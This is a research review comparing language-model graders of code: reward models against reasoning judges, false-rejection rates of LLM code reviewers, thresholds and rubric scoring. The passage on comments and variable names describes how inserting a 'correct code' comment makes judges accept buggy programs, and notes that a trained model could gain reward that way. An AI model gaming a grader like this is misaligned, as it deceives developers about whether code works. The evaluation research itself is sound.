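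These judges compared pairs, so the figures don't translate directly into sensitivity and specificity. But a loss of similar size would matter for a pass rate. If specificity in the 200-answer example fell from 0.60 to 0.54 and the developer didn't notice, they would still report 56% when the true rate was 51%.

Singh and colleagues also trained the older judges further on the newer answers, using one of the three methods. This reduced the loss in accuracy on those answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. Retraining changes a judge's error rates, but the developer can measure the new rates without new human labels by rerunning the judge on answers that people have already labelled. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on those answers as on the ones it will grade next.

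## Which kind of grader judges code quality better?

Published results on code contradict each other. On one benchmark, a scalar reward model beats a yes/no reasoning judge by 20 points. On another, a reasoning judge beats the best reward model by 27 points. Each benchmark tested strong graders of one kind against weak graders of the other, and much of both gaps comes from training data and from how the judges gave their scores. Neither kind has predicted which code developers choose much better than chance.

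### Five qualities of code

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) assembles 8,866 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. In each pair, one program is better on one of five criteria.

| Criterion | Pairs | Main sources of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4,778 | Contest programs before and after a fix, inserted bugs, commits |
| Speed | 1,309 | Measured running times, commits |
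| Memory use | 289 | Commits |
| Readability | 1,499 | Commits |
| Security | 991 | Commits, flaws repaired by a language model |

Commits, which are saved changes to a project's code, supply 39% of the pairs. Paul and colleagues took single-file changes that GitHub projects had accepted and counted the newer version of each file as better. They kept a change only if several language models agreed that it had a clear purpose, such as making the code faster. A language model then wrote a request that either version could plausibly answer. The commit labels therefore reflect both developers' decisions and language models' judgments.

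Paul and colleagues also trained their own scalar reward models, Themis-RM, from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They combined the Bradley-Terry loss with a small penalty on large scores and a loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text. They trained first on about 110,000 general preference pairs, then on more than 350,000 code pairs. About two thirds of the examples came with a description of one criterion, 20% with a description of all the criteria and 15% with no description. The description for memory, for instance, is an instruction to score more memory-efficient answers higher.

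| Grader | Average | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM, 32B | 91.8% | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |
| Athene-RM, 70B | 81.2% | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 80.0% | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 79.1% | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| NVIDIA's reasoning judge, 32B | 71.7% | 79.3% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 57.2% | 64.1% |
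| R3, 14B (writes a rating) | 45.4% | 56.8% | 41.8% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 30.2% |
| LMUnit, 72B (gives a rating) | 27.9% | 39.1% | 20.2% | 6.9% | 11.8% | 14.5% |

The first four graders are scalar reward models. One of them, CodeScaler, learned from programs labelled by tests and scores code without running it. NVIDIA's judge is the yes/no reasoning judge from the earlier matched comparison. The average weights every pair equally, so correctness pairs make up more than half of it.

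Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are largely unusable for qualities such as efficiency and security, and often no better than random. This fits many of the models they tested. A 72B reward model for mathematics, for example, scored 55 to 57% on each of the four criteria other than correctness. But the conclusion understates the performance of Athene, which scored 75 to 78% on memory, readability and security. The better models did worst on speed, where no earlier model exceeded Athene's 67.1% and NVIDIA's judge came within half a point of it.

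### Why some judges score below 50%

LMUnit got only 20 of the 289 memory pairs right, while random guessing would get half right. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the "low resolution" of scores given as text. They do not state how they scored ties, but they almost certainly counted them as errors, and perhaps unusable replies too. If ties had earned half a point, LMUnit could have scored this low only by preferring the worse program in nearly every pair.

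Half credit for ties would change these results considerably. If R3 was right on 80% of the pairs where its two ratings differed, its score of 45.4% would mean that it tied on about 43% of all pairs, and half credit would raise its score to 67%. On the same assumption, LMUnit's score would rise from 28% to about 60%. Both would still trail the best reward models, but by much less than in the table.

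Ties do not explain every low score. AceCodeRM-32B, a scalar reward model, reached only 40.5% on memory, so it must have tended to give higher scores to the programs that used more memory.

Ties probably don't explain the result of NVIDIA's judge either, if Paul and colleagues used its usual log-odds score. In NVIDIA's own tests, that judge scored below a Bradley-Terry model on human labels, and it may have the same weakness here.

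### What the criterion in the prompt adds

Themis-RM receives the criterion in its prompt, much as a yes/no judge does. Paul and colleagues tested how much this helps by changing the 8B model's prompts and training data.

| Version of Themis-RM, 8B | Average | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion in the prompt | 89.8% | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
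| All criteria in the prompt | 88.2% | 90.9% | 81.1% | 92.0% | 82.5% | 91.4% |
| Trained without criteria | 87.9% | 90.6% | 80.8% | 91.0% | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Trained on correctness pairs only | 78.6% | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |

Naming the right criterion adds about 2 points on average and 4 on readability. The model trained without any criteria still scores 8 points higher than the 8B Skywork model, so most of Themis-RM's lead comes from its training pairs. The last row supports this, because a model trained only on correctness does about as badly on speed as the earlier reward models.

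A model that doesn't know the criterion can do this well because the two programs in a pair usually differ in one main respect. Paul and colleagues removed commits that served several purposes. But developers often face trade-offs. A median function that finds the middle element without sorting the whole list is faster on long lists, but harder to read than one that sorts. Which function is better depends on the criterion, so the prompt would probably matter more for such pairs than it does on this benchmark.

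Each of five models trained on a single criterion scored lower on that criterion than the full model did, and the readability model scored only 71.1% on readability. The full model was trained on much more data, so this does not prove that learning one criterion helps with another. Merging the five models into one gave an average of 77.1%, a result Paul and colleagues attribute to the models having learned different score scales.

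### How much of the lead comes from familiar sources?

About three quarters of the test pairs come from sources that also supplied Themis-RM's training data. The commits in the two sets come from different projects and years, but the same procedure selected them. Three collections of contest programs also contributed both training and test pairs. The published results for each source make it possible to separate these pairs from the rest:

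| Grader | All pairs | Sources shared with Themis-RM's training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM, 32B | 91.8% | 91.0% | 94.5% |
| Athene-RM, 70B | 81.2% | 78.6% | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA's reasoning judge | 71.7% | 66.9% | 86.8% |

Themis-RM's lead over Athene falls from 12 points on the shared sources to 5 on the others, while NVIDIA's judge goes from 12 points behind Athene to 3. Both gaps narrow partly because of a ceiling effect, since the other sources contain many easy correctness pairs. Themis-RM still makes only about half as many errors as Athene on those sources. But the large gap between the reward models and the yes/no judge comes mainly from commits and contest programs.

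Readability scores can depend heavily on where the test examples come from. Themis-RM scored 90.2% on readability commits but 59.4% on 128 maintainability fixes checked with CodeQL, a program that looks for known problems in code. Athene's score fell from 77.5% to 53.9%. The CodeQL fixes may be harder to recognise. Themis-RM may also have learned to tell which version of a file is newer, which would help only on commits.

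Language models may still be able to recognise these improvements, despite the low scores on commits. When language models filtered the commits, they had both versions side by side and the developer's description of the change. In the test, a grader gets one version at a time, with a request that gives no hint of what changed.

Specialising in code can also make a reward model worse at grading other text. On RewardBench 2, which covers general tasks, the 8B Themis-RM scored 65.9%, while the Skywork model of the same size scored 76.9%.

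### Ranking many solutions

A reward model's accuracy on pairs poorly predicted how well it ranked many solutions. Paul and colleagues had language models write 40 solutions per contest problem in each of three programming languages. They ran the solutions against tests, then measured the rank correlation between each reward model's ranking and the test results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also tested the reward models on pairs with code altered to mislead a grader.

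| Reward model | Accuracy on Themis pairs | Rank correlation, C++ | Rank correlation, Python | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM, 32B | 91.8% | 0.51 | 0.50 | 81–83% |
| Themis-RM, 8B | 89.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 72–75% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 79.1% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 72–75% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 80.0% | 0.38 | 0.39 | 57–58% |
| Athene-RM, 70B | 81.2% | −0.06 | 0.13 | 52–54% |

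Athene was the best earlier model on pairs, but its rankings of C++ solutions had no useful relation to the test results. CodeScaler matched the 8B Themis-RM despite scoring 11 points lower on pairs. CodeScaler also beat Skywork by at least about 15 points on misleading pairs, although the two were level on ordinary correctness pairs. Training on test results seems to help most when a grader must distinguish between many similar attempts at the same problem.

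Paul and colleagues tested only reward models this way. SWE-RM, the one-word judge of coding agents described earlier, suggests that a yes/no judge trained on test results can also select good solutions.

### Where reasoning judges win on correctness

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. It uses 5,352 pairs built from contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge has to pick the correct program, the correct repair of a faulty program, or the correct unit test. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers, so many of the mistakes are subtle. Jiang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which avoids JudgeBench's penalty for inconsistency.

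| Grader | Programs | Repairs | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| AceCodeRM, 32B (scalar) | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |

The first three are reasoning models. Even the small Qwen3 8B beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model that was not trained to reason at length. This agrees with the results on JudgeBench, where reasoning also helped most when the labels recorded correctness.

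However, the only two reward models in this test were weak. Both were versions of AceCodeRM, trained on about 89,000 pairs of programs by GPT-4o. In *Themis*, the larger version scored 73.7% on correctness, 14 points behind the 8B CodeScaler. *CodeJudgeBench* therefore provides little evidence of how the best current reward models compare with reasoning judges.

Jiang and colleagues also had ten judges rate each program separately from 1 to 5. For four of these judges, the table compares the results of separate rating with the results of reading both programs together. The last column is calculated from the published shares, with ties given half credit.

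| Judge | Comparing two | Rating: right | Rating: wrong | Rating: tie | Rating, half credit for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 76.9% | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.4% | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.9% | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepCoder 14B | 65.9% | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |

Comparison appears 27 to 39 points better than rating when ties count as errors, but 3 to 11 points better when ties get half credit. When QwQ gave the two programs different ratings, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time. Tie rates near 50% also make it more plausible that ties lowered the measured accuracy of the rating judges in *Themis*.

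Jiang and colleagues argue that rating each program separately works poorly because a program is either correct or incorrect. This is a good argument against a five-point scale, but it also supports asking a yes/no question, which they did not test. A judge that answers "Is this program correct?" with a probability would produce few ties.

Swapping the order of the answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When shown only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90.5% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but on 72.9% of the pairs it had written itself. Its own mistakes may be subtler, or it may miss the kinds of errors it makes.

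### What developers choose

Tests cannot show which of two working programs a developer would rather use. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) checked 13 graders against real developers' choices, using about 500 pairs from each of three settings. In code completion, a developer picks one of two suggestions for the next piece of code. In editing, the developer selects some code, describes a change and picks one of two edits. In chat, the developer compares two complete replies.

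Mittal and colleagues report that the best judges were 6 to 18 points above chance. These figures leave out every pair on which a judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which favours judges because those pairs are the hardest for them. The paper's other measure seems to count such pairs as errors, which favours reward models because their scores don't depend on order. The last column below gives an estimate of the average over both orders, calculated from the other two columns.

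| Setting | Grader | Changed verdicts dropped | Changed verdicts as errors | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 65% |
| Completion | GRM, 2B | 60.8% | 60.8% | 61% |
| Editing | GPT-5 mini | 53.8% | 41.6% | 53% |
| Editing | GRM, 2B | 45.8% | 45.8% | 46% |
| Chat | GPT-5 mini | 65.6% | 57.6% | 64% |
| Chat | GRM, 2B | 53.4% | 53.4% | 53% |

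The study's two reward models are GRM, a scalar model built on Gemma 2B, and PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. On the second measure, GRM scored highest of any grader in completion, and PairRM scored highest in editing (47.0%). When scores are averaged over both orders, the judge leads in all three settings, by 4 to 10 points.

GRM's result on completion is probably too high as well. It scored 54.6% on prompts that fit within its input limit and exactly 100% on longer prompts, which were truncated. Mittal and colleagues kept only completions where the developer had accepted the second suggestion, to exclude people who took the first one without looking. If truncation made both inputs identical, a program that picked the second answer in a tie would always be right.

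No grader did much better than chance on editing. The best result with inconsistent verdicts dropped was 56.1%, from a judge that was consistent on only about 285 of the 500 pairs. That result may be luck, because its margin of error is nearly 6 points and it is the highest of 13 results.

The developers' choices are also hard for other people to predict. On 30 pairs per setting, the majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original developer's for 83% of pairs in completion, 67% in editing and 70% in chat. With so few pairs, the chat figure is not clearly different from the most accurate judge's 67.4% when it was consistent.

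### Different weights on the same qualities

To find out why judges and developers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues collected about ten criteria for each setting. GPT-4o proposed some after reading pairs of answers, and others came from three engineers' explanations of their own choices. GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion. The researchers fitted separate logistic regressions for the developers and for each grader to predict their choices from these marks. The coefficients show how much weight each criterion carried.

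Developers and graders gave significantly different weights to eight criteria. In completion, graders gave too much weight to whether the code's logic matched the task and too little to how clear and explicit the code was. In editing, they also undervalued clarity. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued solutions that drew on details of the developer's field.

One completion task asks for the number of consecutive days on which a stock's price was no higher than today's. One suggestion sets the first day's result explicitly and starts its loop at the second day, while the other handles every day in the same loop. The developer chose the first suggestion, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the second, which is more compact.

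Reward models and judges made similar errors. On completion tasks, the coefficient for matching the task's logic was higher than the developers' by 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.67 for PairRM and 0.69 for GRM. A difference of 0.57 means that being better on this criterion raises an answer's odds of winning about 1.8 times as much with GPT-5 as with a developer. GPT-5 and GRM also gave too little weight to clarity. The output format is therefore unlikely to have caused these errors.

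A language model, GPT-5.1, assigned the marks, so if it misread a criterion, the error would distort the weights for everyone. The prompts for completion and chat told the judges to consider "relevance, accuracy, and style" without ranking them. A prompt that gave clarity more weight might bring a judge's judgments closer to those of developers, but Mittal and colleagues leave that test to future work.

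### Judging code after running it

Sometimes a grader disagrees with people because it has less information than they do. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users see two models' programs running before they vote. Users can click through a web page or play a game, and edit the code to test it. Two programs for an image gallery may look equally good to someone reading the code, even though only one displays a working grid of pictures when run.

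Zhuo and colleagues turned about 4,700 conversations into a benchmark called BigCodeReward. They tested judges with and without the results of running the code, such as screenshots, and most judges were substantially more reliable with the results. A judge given only the source code has to infer what the users saw, so some of its errors come from missing information. Better training on code alone would remove only some of them.

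Judges that accept images have a practical advantage on visual work such as web pages and games. The reward models in *Themis* read only text. A developer could add a program's printed output or error messages to the models' input, but the models would need training on such input to use it well.

### The comparison still to be made

*Themis* includes the strongest reward models but no leading commercial judge. *CodeJudgeBench* includes the leading judges of 2025, but its only reward models are two versions of AceCodeRM. Mittal and colleagues use developers' actual choices, but test no reward model larger than 2 billion parameters. Their judges also date from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges would probably find bugs better, but may not predict developers' tastes much better.

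Paul and colleagues did not train a yes/no judge on their 350,000 code pairs. When NVIDIA trained both kinds of grader on similar general data, the output format made little difference, and the same may well be true for code. A direct test would need little new material, because the Themis models are public and Mittal and colleagues plan to release their pairs. The test could run Themis-RM and a current reasoning judge on those pairs, averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of each pair. This would compare a strong grader of each kind on the same developers' choices.

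## How often do yes/no code reviewers reject correct code?

Published false-rejection rates range from about 2% to more than 60%, partly because of faulty labels. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, reported that five models rejected a large share of correct programs, and even more when they had to explain and fix the code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with newer models and found that many of the rejected programs contained bugs. After Farrag corrected the labels, the newer models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix.

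In both studies, the reviewer is a yes/no judge that reads a requirement and a program and checks whether the program meets the requirement, without running the code. Rejecting correct code sends a developer looking for a bug that isn't there, while accepting incorrect code lets a bug through.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen took short Python tasks from three public benchmarks (164 from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs). Each task had one correct program and one buggy one. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another asked for a verdict and an explanation, and the third also asked for corrected code if the verdict was "no". The table shows the average share of correct programs that the five models rejected.

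| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 34.2% | 52.9% | 38.5% |
| Verdict and explanation | 46.7% | 60.9% | 45.5% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 55.2% | 70.5% | 56.5% |

The false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% with the shortest prompt to 7.9% with the longest, so the longer prompt made reviewers stricter rather than more accurate. The effect was largest for GPT-4o. On MBPP, the longest prompt removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections.

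Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by the reason given. In 48% of them, the reviewer claimed that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the reviewer relied on a requirement that the task did not state, in 13% it claimed a boundary error, and in 12% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

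### Tests that never ran

Farrag reused the programs and prompts with six recent models from six vendors, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, after checking the labels. The MBPP test code defined a function containing three assertions but never called it, so any program that loaded passed, including 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag called the function, all the buggy programs failed, but so did 26 of the 533 programs labelled correct.

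The 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 different requirements, so one mislabelled program could count against a reviewer several times. More than half of the distinct buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which reviewers are prompted to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of these programs matched a program with no known defect, so a reviewer that followed its instructions and accepted them was marked wrong.

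Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests, dropped those whose label did not match the result, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The resulting set has 424 correct and 612 buggy programs, with labels Farrag calls audited.

Some of these labels were wrong. Farrag took the programs that were labeled correct but that reviewers had rejected, ran them on inputs that the requirement allows, and eventually found defects in 79 of the 424. One of them should return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The program had passed because its tests didn't include that input. The 3.7% and 5.9% come from the adjudicated labels, which exclude these 79 programs.

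### Newer models or better labels?

| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

With the original labels, the newer models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones. The sampling settings and system prompt also changed, so the newer models may not explain the whole drop. Correcting the labels then cut the rejection rate for the longest prompt from 20.3% to 5.9%, a further factor of 3.4. The change of models accounts for about 40 percentage points of the 55-point fall, and the corrected labels for about 14. This split is approximate because the audited row also adds Java and uses a stricter method of reading verdicts.

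Label errors alone cannot explain the original result. Farrag found defects in nearly a fifth of the audited programs. If a fifth of the programs in the original study were also defective, and the older models had rejected all of them, those models would still have rejected about half of the correct programs, since (0.607 − 0.2) / 0.8 is 0.51.

In every row, prompting for an explanation and a fix produced 1.4 to 1.6 times as many false rejections. Because the starting rate was lower with adjudicated labels, the absolute increase was only 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 3.2), compared with 18.8 in the original study.

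### The bugs that reviewers missed

Faulty labels can also make a worse reviewer look better. A reviewer that made no mistakes would reject all 79 defective programs and so would have a false rejection rate of 18.6% under the audited labels. With the longest prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 also scored 18.6%, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.8%. That is only 16 of the 424 programs, so Opus must have accepted at least 63 of the 79 defective ones. Some of those acceptances are excusable, because 29 of the 79 programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as when an integer grows too large for its type. But Opus also accepted at least 34 of the other 50.

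Farrag's false acceptance rates, 1.0% for a verdict alone and 0.8% with an explanation and fix, do not count these misses, because those rates come from the buggy set, where most programs contain a planted bug. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often the six reviewers caught the 79 hidden defects. With the longest prompt, they rejected these programs in 285 of 474 reviews, or about 60%. For a verdict alone, the reported rates imply about 40%. Both figures are probably too high, especially the 60%, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected under the longest prompt.

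### Running the code and the fixes

Showing reviewers what the program returned on the requirement's own examples lowered false rejection by only 1.5 points with audited labels and 0.4 points with adjudicated ones, which could be chance.

Farrag also tried a coding agent that could run code, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra. Of the audited HumanEval programs, it accepted none of the 157 buggy ones but rejected 26 (18%) of the 143 labelled correct. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of these it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. Those runs could show whether the rewrite worked, but not whether the original program had the bug.

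When the reviewer correctly rejected a program, 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests, or 85.1% on the two most thorough sets of tests. Of 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, 35 (29%) failed the tests or did not run.

Jin and Chen proposed using the fix to check the verdict. Their filter runs the original program and the fix on tests and on extra inputs written by a model. It overturns the rejection if the two programs behave the same, or if the original passes and the fix fails. In their study, this lowered the false rejection rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. In Farrag's study, it overturned only 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct. In 82 other cases, the two programs gave different outputs on some input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the fix's output in 57 and the "correct"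 program's in only 2. Many of the rejections that the filter did not overturn were therefore right.

### What 100 reviews would cost

Suppose developers submit 100 programs and 10 are buggy. At Farrag's adjudicated rates, a reviewer that gives only a verdict rejects 3.3 correct programs (90 × 0.037) and 9.9 buggy ones (10 × 0.99). A reviewer also asked for an explanation and a fix rejects 5.3 correct programs and still rejects 9.9 buggy ones, and about 9.2 of its fixes pass the tests.

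| Buggy programs per 100 | Output | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs rejected | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Verdict only | 3.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 2 | With explanation and fix | 5.8 | 2.0 | 74% |
| 10 | Verdict only | 3.3 | 9.9 | 25% |
| 10 | With explanation and fix | 5.3 | 9.9 | 35% |
| 30 | Verdict only | 2.6 | 29.7 | 8% |
| 30 | With explanation and fix | 4.1 | 29.8 | 12% |

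The reviewer is equally accurate throughout the table, but a "no" is much more likely to be wrong when bugs are rare. With the explanation-and-fix prompt, half of all rejections are wrong when 5.6% of programs are buggy, and more than half are wrong when the share is lower. At the original study's average rates, the same prompt would reject about 55 of 90 correct programs and 9 of 10 buggy ones, so 86% of its rejections would be wrong.

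These numbers are for bugs as easy to spot as the planted ones. If the 10 bugs were as hard to find as the 79 hidden defects, a prompt asking only for a verdict would catch about 4 and the longer prompt about 6, though the way Farrag searched for the defects exaggerates the longer prompt's advantage.

### Circuit designs

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has a correct and a buggy version of each of 114 designs, with every label confirmed by simulation. Most of the bugs are real mistakes by code-writing models. The reviewer sees one version and gives a verdict, then a short reason. Individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and 11 of the 12 accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

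Mahmud then told the models to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step and to give their reason before their verdict. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Reviewer | False rejection, verdict first | False rejection, reason first | False acceptance, verdict first | False acceptance, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
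| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

Reasoning before the verdict greatly reduced false rejection for the stricter models, although GPT-4.1 and Llama also missed more bugs. By contrast, Jin and Chen found that explanations made reviewers reject more correct code, but their prompts asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation could not inform it. Mahmud also tested the verdict-first order, on three models. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while asking for it before the verdict raised accuracy by 13.2.

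Label errors had the opposite effect on this benchmark, inflating the number of false acceptances. Six of the original 120 "buggy" designs were equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. Mahmud removed them after finding that they accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent false acceptances.

Mahmud's results also suggest that planted bugs are too easy to catch. On 42 designs that had both kinds of bug, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operator or value.

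### Choosing a threshold

A bare verdict fixes the balance between the two errors, but a score lets the developer choose it. The developer accepts a program if its verdict probability is at least some threshold t. Raising t can only reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections. Suppose a reviewer scores 90 correct and 10 buggy programs like this:

| Verdict probability | Correct programs | Buggy programs |
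|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 or above | 83 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the reviewer rejects 1 correct program and accepts 2 buggy ones. At 0.9, it rejects 7 correct programs and accepts no buggy ones. At 0.1, it rejects no correct programs and accepts 5 buggy ones.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two errors:

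t = cost of a false acceptance / (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If a missed bug is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t is 0.9. The same threshold applies to a scalar reward model's score once Platt scaling has turned it into a probability. With the earlier values of a = 0.8 and b = −1.6, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a score of about 4.7, and 0.5 to a score of 2. But because of the score's free constant, a single cut-off may be strict for some tasks and lenient for others.

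No published study seems to measure both error rates across a range of thresholds for verdict probabilities or reward scores on this task. Farrag lists confidence thresholds as untested. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It had four models write down the probability that each of 517 programming contest submissions would be accepted, and compared the answers with the contest's own verdicts. One judge used only 8 different values, and for one judge only 6 of 99 possible thresholds had a distinct effect. Stated confidence was even less useful for Gemma 4 in Mahmud's study. The model reported full confidence on 224 of 228 designs and was wrong on about a fifth of them, so almost any threshold would give the same verdicts.

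A threshold can keep both error rates at 10% or lower only if AUC is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.70 on the contest submissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.77, so neither has such a threshold. SWE-RM, which Shum and colleagues trained to judge coding agents, doesn't have one either, because its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 on the three agents they tested.

Developers can also trade false rejections for false acceptances, or the reverse, by combining reviewers, and Mahmud measured this. Rejecting a design only if both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected it gave 1 false rejection and 4 false acceptances on the 114 pairs. Rejecting a design if either Haiku or Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected it gave 16 false rejections and no false acceptances. Taking the majority of five runs of the same model did not help, because all five runs agreed on 93 to 94% of designs.

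### Comments and variable names

The text around the code can also shift the balance between the two errors. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect contest solutions and changed only their comments or variable names, or added functions that the program never calls. The judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. These are the results for Python:

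| Change to the program | GPT-4o, false rejection | GPT-4o, false acceptance | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false rejection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 36.9% | 35.8% | 19.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 7.8% | 49.0% | 17.2% | 34.7% |
| Random variable names | 12.7% | 44.6% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 39.5% | 17.5% | 51.3% | 14.5% |

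Adding the comment "correct code" made both judges more lenient towards correct and incorrect programs alike, and random variable names also made them more lenient. Comments describing the wrong task made them stricter. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by such changes.

If such a judge supplied the reward in training, a model could get a higher reward by adding the comment than by fixing the bug. Developers can prevent this by stripping comments before the judge reads the code, but the judge would also lose comments that explain what the code is meant to do. Variable names are harder to neutralise, since replacing them with random ones also made the judges accept more bugs.

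## How reliable are yes/no rubrics for grading software work?

The best-documented language-model judges agree with people on individual items in software rubrics nearly as often as people agree with one another. The total score can still be unreliable. When every item must pass, small error rates add up quickly, and good work fails if an item requires the wrong thing, even if the judge applies that item correctly.

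### From items to a score

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 284 tasks of three kinds: answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Software engineers wrote a rubric for each task, averaging 10.5 items for questions and about 17 for the other two kinds. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, receives the task, the agent's work and one item, and replies "YES" or "NO" with a justification. Some items describe faults, such as adding a dependency on unsafe code. For those, "YES" means the fault is present, and a separate program reverses the verdict.

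An agent solves a task only if every mandatory item passes. On testing and refactoring tasks, its code must also pass checks that run it. One question was about an email service that sometimes sends replies to the wrong user, and a complete answer needed three observations from running the program. GPT-5.4 made two of them precisely but failed because it never tried a reply that matched no contact. Sonnet 4.6 met 67% of the rubric and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 33%. Averaging the rubric items would give Sonnet twice Gemini's score, but all three models get zero when every item must pass.

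*SLR-Eval* (2026) uses a weighted average instead. Agents read 58 real design proposals for open-source projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, and list flaws and fixes. The rubrics contain 1,726 items, about 30 per proposal, based on reviews by the projects' own experts. An item scores 1 if the agent's list satisfies it, 0 if it does not, and −1 if the list contradicts it. Related items form a group, and every item and group has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. If a group's items have weights of 2, 1 and 3 and score 1, 0 and 1, the group scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.83. The same calculation then combines the group scores.

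### How small errors add up

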